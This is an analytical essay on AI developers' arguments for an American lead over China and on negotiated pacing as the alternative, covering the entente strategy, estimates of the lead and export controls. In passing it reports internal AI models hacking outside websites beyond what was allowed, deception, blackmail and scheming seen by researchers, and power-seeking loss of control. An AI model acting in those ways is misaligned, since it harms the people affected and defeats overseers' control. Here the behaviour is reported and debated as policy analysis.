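# AI developers' case for a democratic lead in AI, and agreements with China as the alternative

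## Why it matters whether rivals could have agreed to slow down

The dominance argument is that democracies, led by the United States, must gain and keep a decisive lead in artificial intelligence (AI) over authoritarian states, above all China. The heads of several American AI companies make this argument, and some of them also say that the systems they are building could be catastrophic. This is puzzling because people who think a technology may escape human control do not ordinarily hurry to build it. Their usual explanation is that China will build it if they do not, and that the world is safer if the more careful side builds it first.

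In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter warning of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun human understanding and control. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, later endorsed the letter. Meanwhile, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was arguing that AI rules would help China to "global AI superiority", a line quoted by the historian Niall Ferguson in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). The US government reasons similarly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause."

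When Bessent says "can't," he is claiming that there is no choice. Whether that claim is justified depends on what else the United States and its AI companies could have done.

### The way-out rule

People ordinarily accept "I had no choice" as an excuse only from someone who had no reasonable way out. Suppose a man who has been drinking drives an injured friend to the hospital. Most people would excuse him if no ambulance could have come in time, but not if he never called for one, even though his friend did need a doctor. He does not have to show that he tried everything. An alternative counts against him only if it was open to him, had a fair chance of working and was no worse than the danger it would have avoided. He also does not have to call if he has good reason to believe that the phone line is dead, though a convenient guess is not a good reason. He cannot use the dead line as an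 excuse if he cut it himself.

For AI developers, the most discussed way out is an agreement between the United States and China to slow down. Unlike an ambulance, an agreement needs a rival's consent, so its absence does not prove that nobody tried. Companies also cannot sign treaties, but they can ask their governments for an agreement, help work out the terms, and avoid making one harder to reach. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist has written in favor of "coordinating to slow down future development as needed". As the Center for American Progress points out, neither company has begun a formal pause of its own. The way-out rule requires a serious attempt at a coordinated slowdown, but it does not obviously require a company to pause alone, because doing so may only hand its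 place to a competitor.

### Basic concepts

The *lead* is how many months the best American AI models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. *Compute* means the chips and computing capacity developers need to train and run AI models. The United States and its allies try to protect the lead with *export controls*, rules that limit the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

*Distillation* is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a follower catch up cheaply. Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, and other Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, using millions of exchanges, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Many Chinese models are also *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run the trained model and the developer cannot take it back.

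*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Much of the worry behind pacing is about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their more capable successors.

In diplomacy, *Track I* talks are between governments, and *Track II* talks are unofficial meetings of experts who may then inform their governments. *Verification* is how each party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it, for example by inspecting data centers.

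### Three views of agreements with China

People who want an American lead do not agree about what it is for.

Some want a lead instead of an agreement. They expect Beijing to refuse any limits or cheat on them, so they see staying ahead as the only protection. Bessent's remark is close to this view. A lead has the advantage of requiring no trust or inspectors, and it would still be worth something against a government that lies. But the effort to stay ahead has no natural end, because the country behind will keep trying to catch up and the country in front can never slow down for long.

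Others think democracies should offer an agreement only once they are so far ahead that their rivals would gain more by accepting terms than by racing on. The best-known version is the "entente strategy" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in 2024. The agreement comes late in this plan, which works only if the lead becomes large enough before the dangerous systems arrive.

The United States could also seek an agreement with China now while keeping its lead in case the talks fail. The Center for American Progress comes close to this position. Its report calls for immediate talks on pacing, defends the right of American companies to guard their technology, and argues that the talks need only self-interest on both sides. According to the report, the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an uncontrollable AI system from a hurried American company could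 threaten that. Ferguson gives an agreement even higher priority. He wants a rapid move to détente with China, built on AI arms control, and thinks it would also calm the race among American companies.

If Beijing offered serious talks tomorrow, someone who wants a lead instead of an agreement would refuse. Someone who wants the lead first would delay, and someone who wants it as insurance would accept while keeping the export controls in place. Each response needs a different justification under the way-out rule. Refusing makes sense only if an agreement is really impossible, and delaying makes sense only if one will still be possible later. The insurance view fits the rule most easily, provided its holders are actually seeking an agreement and not just saying they would like one.

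### How far ahead the United States is

All three views depend on there being a lead, so its size matters. The usual way to measure it is to take a Chinese model, find the first American model that did equally well on the same tests, and count the months between their releases. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the index when it came out in December 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini had reached 144.9 in April, about seven and a half months earlier.

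Government testers have produced similar figures for 2026, but the results depend heavily on the test. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a newer Chinese model and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model only on hacking. On short tasks that each require a particular skill, it matched an American model released five months earlier. In a long simulated attack on a corporate network, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier, which was itself behind the frontier when it came out. The best open-weight model in the British comparison, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind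 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk to "say 3-5 months" from six to nine months, though the earlier figure was debated. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that some analysts put the gap at weeks. Epoch AI's broader measure fits Lambert's range better, with the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That measure is only a proxy for the gap between the two countries, since some open models are American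 and some Chinese models are closed.

Estimates of the gap from the autumn are mixed. In September, Volz and Metz's *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (2026) reported that Western experts generally put it at around six months. The same month, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put its score at only 46 or 47, more than ten points below the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis had presumably made the index harder since July, because the improved model scored lower than its predecessor.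 By late November, the gap was said to be widening. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

Other measures express the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3% in October. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which compares 447 models, puts the gap between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the metric. It also found that developers' own reported scores are about five percentage points too high, with no significant difference between American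 and Chinese companies.

At the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index, a gap that corresponded to more than half a year of progress. For a policy of slowing down, the lag in months is more useful than the percentage, because it shows how much time the leading country could give up before its rival caught up.

A fair estimate of the lead in late 2026 is six months, give or take three. This estimate covers only models that the public can use. Developers also have unreleased models, which count toward a country's true lead.

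The gap in compute is probably wider, though the public numbers are older and rougher. Volz and Metz call chips the one undeniable American advantage. Epoch AI's estimates, which it labels speculative, put the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They put Qwen3-Max, which the Chinese company Alibaba released two months later, at 1.5 × 10²⁵, or about 3% as many. Yet Qwen3-Max scored only about two points lower on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat both with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, so a large advantage in compute does not produce a proportionate advantage in model performance. Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer, despite export controls, Axios reported. The controls may still slow Chinese developers. A shortage of advanced computing could lengthen the time between Moonshot's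 releases from six months to a year or longer, according to EconoTimes.

### Main events, October 2024 to December 2026

- **October 2024:** Amodei publishes the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which contains the entente strategy.
- **November 2024:** Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agree that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model that comes close to the best American systems.
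- **July 2025:** The White House publishes its AI action plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
- **May 2026:** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi hold a summit.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs an order asking some AI companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that internal models of theirs hacked outside websites.
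- **July 28, 2026:** AI company employees publish their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".
- **September 8, 2026:** Bessent rejects a pause on the ground that China would not join it.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for a slowdown.
- **September 23, 2026:** Xi begins a state visit to Washington, with the pace of AI development among the possible subjects.
- **October 23, 2026:** Moonshot introduces Kimi K3.1 Pro, and releases its weights on November 4.
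- **November 2026:** Amodei proposes pacing legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.
- **December 4, 2026:** EconoTimes reports on a document, attributed to DeepSeek, that sets three tiers for releasing models.

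## The argument that democracies must lead first and negotiate later

Dario Amodei warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, so to defend his entente strategy he has to show that leading first reduces the danger of racing, rather than deny that the danger exists.

### Five steps to a settlement

Amodei first described the strategy in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He worries that AI does not naturally favor democracy and is likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats rely on. He therefore wants democracies to be ahead when "powerful AI" arrives. He uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

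He took the name "entente" from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organization, and presented the plan as his "current guess". It has five steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips and chipmaking machines, and scales up its AI quickly.
2. The coalition blocks or delays its adversaries' access to the same chips and machines.
3. It uses AI to gain clear military superiority.
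4. It shares the benefits of AI with countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
5. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition in return for the same benefits.

Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won. He thinks even a temporary advantage could be enough, because democracies might use it to gain a permanent one.

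Only the last step involves a settlement with rivals, and that settlement is about who leads the world. The plan does not require either side to slow down or admit inspectors, although a coalition that had won could presumably demand both.

### How the plan changed

Three months later, the release of DeepSeek's R1 led many people to conclude that export controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that they mattered more than ever. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many, both countries would have powerful AI, and China might then pull ahead because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while, and they might stay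 ahead by using it to build better AI. In a footnote, he added that the aim was to keep China from military dominance and that everyone should share in AI's benefits to science and medicine.

In February 2025, Amodei explained to Jordan Schneider of the publication ChinaTalk how a lead could also make AI safer. When two countries are level, neither can slow down without falling behind, and opponents of any American safety law can object that China will jump ahead, an objection Amodei called "absolutely correct". But if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei prefers to hold China back with export controls, because speeding up uses time that developers could have spent on safety. If the United States spent the same quarter of its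 lead on safety, the lead of about six months in late 2026 would allow six weeks of extra work.

This idea of a buffer was central to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. The essay argued that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially was "fundamentally untenable", though Amodei called for a slowdown eight months later. He expected authoritarian countries to keep going even if every company in the democracies stopped, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. He thought "a slight moderation" was possible if democracies denied chips to autocracies and spent some of the time gained on building AI more carefully. In a footnote, he limited that time to a few years, because he thought China would eventually make its own chips.

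By June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed terms of membership for the coalition. Members would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, spread AI's medical and economic benefits, defend one another, and cooperate on job losses. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Less democratic countries could join once they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, Amodei argues, democracies would still be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed out.

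Amodei's 2024 plan ended with the adversaries accepting a bargain, but by 2026 the plan also had to work if they never accepted one. The later version is more realistic, but it leaves a contained country free to build whatever AI it can. Amodei also never specified how large a lead democracies would need before negotiating.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

On May 14, 2026, Anthropic gave a figure for the lead it wanted. Its *2028* (2026) describes two possible worlds, both with powerful AI.

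In the good scenario, the United States has closed the loopholes in its export controls. Its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. If an American company makes a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI supports most of the world economy and discourages aggression. The United States also has "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition.

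In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, thanks to smuggled, rented and licensed American chips and to distillation. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. It also sells cheap systems abroad that are good enough for most buyers. Its hackers have gained more access to critical infrastructure in most countries.

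The United States is still ahead in the bad scenario. Anthropic claims that a lead of a few months, roughly what the United States had in late 2026, is too small to bring safety or influence.

Anthropic recommends tighter export controls, action against distillation, and support for exports of American AI. All three policies would also protect Anthropic from competitors who copy its models or undercut its prices. This does not make the policies wrong, and in June Amodei asked for binding rules on companies like his own, including a government power to block dangerous models. But none of the three policies concerns negotiation. Anthropic supports safety discussions with Chinese experts "when possible" and writes that the prospects for engagement are "best" when the United States has a large advantage. It also warns against the word "race", because the competition has no finish line. People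 who want to negotiate after winning therefore need some other way to decide when their lead is large enough.

Anthropic argues that a close race would be bad for safety because companies on both sides would hurry their releases. It also gives evidence that Chinese developers are less careful:

- Only three of 13 top Chinese AI labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
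- CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The figure for American models was 8%.
- An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than leading American models.

The test results are good evidence that some Chinese models were easier to misuse. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, since users can remove any safeguards. The count of 13 labs is weaker evidence, because companies may run tests they do not publish. None of these findings measures how well a Chinese company would control a system much more powerful than today's.

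### Whether authoritarian AI is a grave danger

The argument for leading first holds only if AI would be gravely dangerous in authoritarian hands, democracies can hold a lead, that lead would make their rivals more willing to accept terms, and the leading country can control the AI it builds.

The danger of authoritarian AI is the easiest part of the argument to support. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Amodei fears that armed drones, automated surveillance and personalized propaganda would remove this limit on their power. Part of this is already happening in Xinjiang, where, as Anthropic points out, Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications on a scale that human officers could not manage alone.

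Amodei also fears conquest. In his June essay, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He argues that nuclear weapons might not protect even the major powers, because AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He admits that this may prove impossible but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

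A lead protects against conquest much better than against repression, because a police state does not need the newest model. If China were 12 to 24 months behind, its government would have the surveillance tools of 2028 by 2029 or 2030. Amodei himself thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. To prevent it, democracies would have to keep powerful AI from China permanently, which he does not think export controls can do, or persuade Beijing to accept limits on how it uses AI.

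A decisive lead would also give great power to the democracies that held it. Amodei worries most that the Chinese Communist Party will use AI to seize power, and second most that democracies with advanced AI will. AI weapons and surveillance need few operators, so a government could turn them on its own citizens without the cooperation of many people. He would therefore forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he notes that existing safeguards in some democracies are already eroding. These limits would have to be in place before the lead became decisive, because a government that already held such power would be hard to restrain.

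### Whether democracies can hold the lead

Anthropic bases its case for a lasting lead on compute. It reports that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. These figures match those in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which favored Huawei by assuming it would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output still fell relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia's was projected to grow faster. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. The main limit on Huawei's production is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

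The production figures make China's position look worse than it is, because Chinese developers also use American chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington research center CSIS, compares all the AI chips in each country. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, or about three to one. The gap in computing power is larger, because American chips are better. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's leading chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's.

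Anthropic also cites a study forecasting that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. But Washington has also loosened them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that a new export rule could allow up to a million chips to be sold to China, supplying about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture domestically in a year. The rule does not guarantee sales, however. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, confirmed that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026).

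So far, the American advantage in compute has not produced the lead that Anthropic wants. In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. The gap was still under a year in late 2026. Even the low end of Anthropic's target, 12 months, is near the top of the range of gaps that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025.

Anthropic blames loopholes in the chip restrictions for how small the gap with Chinese models has stayed. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Current law does not prevent this because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Epoch AI reports that smuggling grew as the United States tightened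 its rules. Analysts thought the volume was fairly low in late 2023, but journalists found widespread evidence of smuggling in 2024. If loopholes explain why the gap stayed small, closing them should widen it. Reports from November 2026 that Chinese models were falling further behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation, are early evidence for Anthropic's explanation.

Critics doubt that better enforcement would be enough. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that the controls alone "will largely fail" to slow China, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a ban pushes China to develop its own chips more effectively. Huawei's forecast that its AI chip revenue will rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 fits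 that argument. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its chip program years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips.

Both sides may be right, since Huawei can grow quickly and still produce a small fraction of what Nvidia does. The case for export controls then depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei told Schneider that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but that the important period would end by 2030. If he is right about the timing, the controls could delay China when it matters most, but if powerful AI takes much longer, they could leave the United States facing a stronger Chinese chip industry.

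The United States might also keep an advantage without having better models. RAND argues that people worry too much about rivals matching American models, because a country with more compute can run many more copies of its AI. This could preserve American economic and military strength, but it would not give developers more time to work on safety, because a rival with an equally good model would already have caught up.

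### Whether a lead brings leverage

A rival that is far behind has less reason to hope it will win than one that is close behind, so it may be less likely to refuse a deal. This is the best reason to think that a lead would help in negotiations, but Anthropic offers no historical evidence for it.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt this argument. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) finds the case for having more nuclear weapons than a rival "seriously flawed". It concludes that advocates of superiority overstate how well nuclear weapons compel other states, and that how a crisis unfolds depends heavily on the people and circumstances involved.

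AI superiority could be more useful than nuclear superiority. A government can hardly use nuclear weapons to win a trade dispute, but it could use better AI every day in business, espionage and defense. It could also offer access to that AI as a reward. But if Beijing thought the American lead would grow large enough to overcome its nuclear deterrent, it might act before that happened.

Leverage also depends on what the leader demands. Under Amodei's 2026 terms, China would have to give up AI-powered repression to join the coalition. In his January essay, he raised the possibility that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. The Chinese Communist Party would probably resist such terms much more than an agreement not to build AI that nobody can control.

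In his interview with Schneider, Amodei gave a different account of what might bring China to an agreement. He was "relatively skeptical" about cooperation but thought the United States should try. He believed an American delegation had found little Chinese interest in AI safety. He said this could change if there were compelling evidence that AI threatened the United States, China and every other country. Such evidence could persuade both countries whether or not one was ahead. If so, researching the danger and sharing the results might do more for an agreement than a longer lead would.

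Timing is another problem. In Anthropic's good scenario, the United States has a lead of 12 to 24 months and powerful AI by 2028. Negotiations that began only then could still limit how powerful AI is used, but they would be too late to slow its creation. An American government whose lead was growing would also have less reason to accept limits on itself. Anthropic's own timetable therefore makes delay hard to justify under the way-out rule, at least for an agreement to slow down. Starting talks now, as the insurance view recommends, would avoid this problem.

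### Whether the leader can control what it builds

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the entente strategy in the same month that Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, is a "suicide race" rather than an arms race. Both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

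Tegmark argues that if the West tries to scale up quickly, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to win. He expects that developers will then probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Forecasts for AGI have shortened from decades to years, he points out, while research on control has gone more slowly than many expected. He thinks most of that research trains models not to say bad things but does not stop them from wanting bad things. He challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He does not believe any company is keeping one secret, because even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner could control its AI.

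If Tegmark is right that no country could control the AI it is racing to build, it hardly matters which country builds it first. A dictator can only use an AI that obeys, so the system would be no more useful to China than to the United States.

Amodei replies in his January 2026 essay that loss of control is not inevitable, or even probable from first principles. The usual argument for it is that an AI trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei thinks people who argue this mistake a plausible story for a proof. He writes that real models pick up humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, rather than pursuing one goal at all costs, and that developers can influence which personalities emerge.

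But Amodei also lists deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviors researchers have already seen, and he accepts that misalignment, in which an AI's aims conflict with those of its makers, is a real risk. Six months after he wrote this, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their internal models had hacked outside websites. Amodei gives good reasons to doubt that a race must end in disaster, but he does not show that the winner could control its AI.

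One reader, replying below Tegmark's essay, suggested that the two sides really disagree about whether loss of control or permanent authoritarianism is the greater danger. Racing makes sense for someone who thinks that haste adds little to the risk of losing control and that slowing down adds a lot to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who thinks that haste makes losing control much more likely should prefer to slow down, even at some risk of falling behind.

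The strongest reply on Amodei's side is that a lead provides a buffer. A country two years ahead can stop for six months, which a country level with its rival cannot easily do. Denying chips to China also slows one side without speeding up the other. This answers much of Tegmark's objection, which assumes that the leader will keep racing, but only if the leader uses part of its lead to work on safety. The 2024 plan also called for "scaling quickly", which leaves companies less time to learn how to control their systems.

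Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. He would let companies develop it freely under national safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards because neither wants AI it cannot control. They could then coordinate their rules and press other countries to follow.

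This would need less trust than a treaty, but it works only if both governments believe AGI is uncontrollable. If Chinese leaders thought they could control it, they could continue developing it while American companies waited. Another reader similarly replied to the essay that the winning move is "agreement", which is different from refusing to play. Tegmark's definition also leaves the hardest problem unsolved, which is how regulators would tell which systems people can control, and even a controllable system could help someone build an uncontrollable one.

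### The countries outside the coalition

The coalition would also have trouble with dangers that begin outside it. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a commentary for the peace research organization Toda Institute, Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's support for binding regulation but thinks Amodei's international plan is too narrow. A disease designed with the help of AI, or the damage from an AI that escaped control, would spread to members and nonmembers alike. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and some of those will be in countries the coalition does not trust. Ryan adds that governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

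Amodei often compares AI to nuclear weapons, but Ryan argues that he neglects how governments dealt with those weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections were meant to cover rivals as well as friends. Ryan accepts that inspection is harder in biology and computing. In 2001, for instance, the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons, ending a decade of work. Ryan takes this difficulty as a reason to start designing inspections early.

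Developing countries also object that they appear in Amodei's June essay mainly as recipients of the coalition's benefits, although weak hospitals and poor cyber defenses leave many of them especially exposed. Ryan wants these countries to help set the standards for testing AI. Ryan also wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major advance, and a body broader than any one coalition to have authority to restrict the most dangerous systems.

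Amodei could reply that his coalition is open to any country that meets its standards, and that a few democracies can act faster than the United Nations. Speed matters a great deal if powerful AI is only a year or two away. Ryan does not explain why Washington or Beijing would let an international body restrict a technology that both consider vital. But a coalition without China could not apply its safety rules to the world's second-largest AI power. Denying China chips might slow dangerous work there, but it would not let the coalition see or stop it.

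## What AI companies have told governments about China

Amodei wrote his essays for the general public. When he and other company leaders address the US government, they say less about how the contest with China might end and more about what they want the government to do. Under the way-out rule, it matters whether their requests include an agreement with China.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in Beijing by video link that China should play a key role in shaping AI safety rules. He said the stakes for global cooperation had "never been higher", according to The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023).

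A year later, in a July 2024 Washington Post article, Altman gave Americans a different message. He described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI that authoritarian governments use to expand their power, and concluded that "there is no third option" (quoted in Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would force American companies to hand over user data and would develop new cyberweapons.

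Altman wanted better security at AI companies, many more data centers and power plants, clearer rules on exports and foreign investment, and new institutions for governing AI globally. Axios (2024) reports that he suggested two models for such an institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's addresses. A nuclear-style inspection agency would be of little use without China, so Altman's claim that there was "no third option" did not necessarily rule out an agreement. That claim did help his case for public support. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to present AI companies as a "national champion", as every new technology industry does when it seeks subsidies.

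OpenAI's requests became much more detailed in March 2025, when the White House was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan. In the company's comments, Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead was "not wide".

Lehane used this danger to argue against state AI laws. He counted them among China's advantages because American companies would have to obey them and Chinese companies mostly would not. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal program whose members would be exempt from state rules on the security of advanced models.

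Lehane made a similar argument about copyright. He said Chinese developers would train on copyrighted works regardless of American law, so if American companies lost the right to do so, "the race for AI is effectively over". A rule that binds only one side can be a handicap, but this claim is too strong. American companies might be able to pay to license the data, and they would still have far more chips than Chinese developers.

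OpenAI also asked for tax credits and loans for data centers, faster permits and faster government purchasing of AI. On exports, it wanted to keep the structure of the AI diffusion rule, a January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American chips. OpenAI proposed moving more countries into the top tier, removing the limits on how much compute they could buy, and denying China both advanced chips and access to "democratic AI systems". Yet it also wanted American open-source models to spread widely, which anyone in China could download. Lehane did not mention talks with Beijing.

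In *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, Altman (2025) did not name China but said that an American-led version of AI must prevail over "an authoritarian one". Most of the testimony described OpenAI's work and what he expected from AI over the next few years, but he also said that the country needed much more infrastructure. He promoted Stargate, a $500 billion investment in American data centers, and offered to help other countries build their own if they put money into Stargate, so spreading democratic AI would also help finance OpenAI's expansion. At the hearing, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI, Fortune (2025) reported. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called this hands-off position a notable shift for Altman. In October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that keeping the lead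 depended on "chips, data, talent and energy".

### OpenAI in late 2026

OpenAI began to speak about international cooperation again during the week of Xi's state visit to Washington. On September 21, it asked the US government to work with other countries on technical standards for the most advanced AI, including standards for recursive self-improvement (*OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, 2026). The next day, one of its executives was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China and called communication a "starting place" (Capelouto, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*, 2026). Altman then told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

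Common technical standards would be a useful start, because two governments that wanted to ban a dangerous kind of system would first have to agree on how to recognize one. But standards do not limit what anyone may build, and Beijing may not trust standards that Washington leads.

OpenAI's position on chips was less steady. By October 20, aides and lobbyists were saying the company had stopped pushing for export controls on China (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Less than four weeks later, it was backing an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips (Seyfferth, 2026, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*). Why OpenAI changed course is unclear. It had a commercial reason not to quarrel with Nvidia, since it had used Nvidia's chips to launch ChatGPT.

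On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, while acknowledging that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The technology commentator Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that the essay gives governments no role and has no means of enforcement. It is therefore a weaker basis for an agreement with China than OpenAI's September request to Washington.

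### Anthropic's focus on chips

Anthropic has asked for much the same thing since early 2025. After an international AI summit in Paris that February, it said that democracies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use the technology to gain global military dominance. It wanted governments to pay more attention to the supply of chips and chipmaking machines, and international discussions to deal more fully with misuse and with AI systems that act on their own. It did not say whether China should take part in those discussions.

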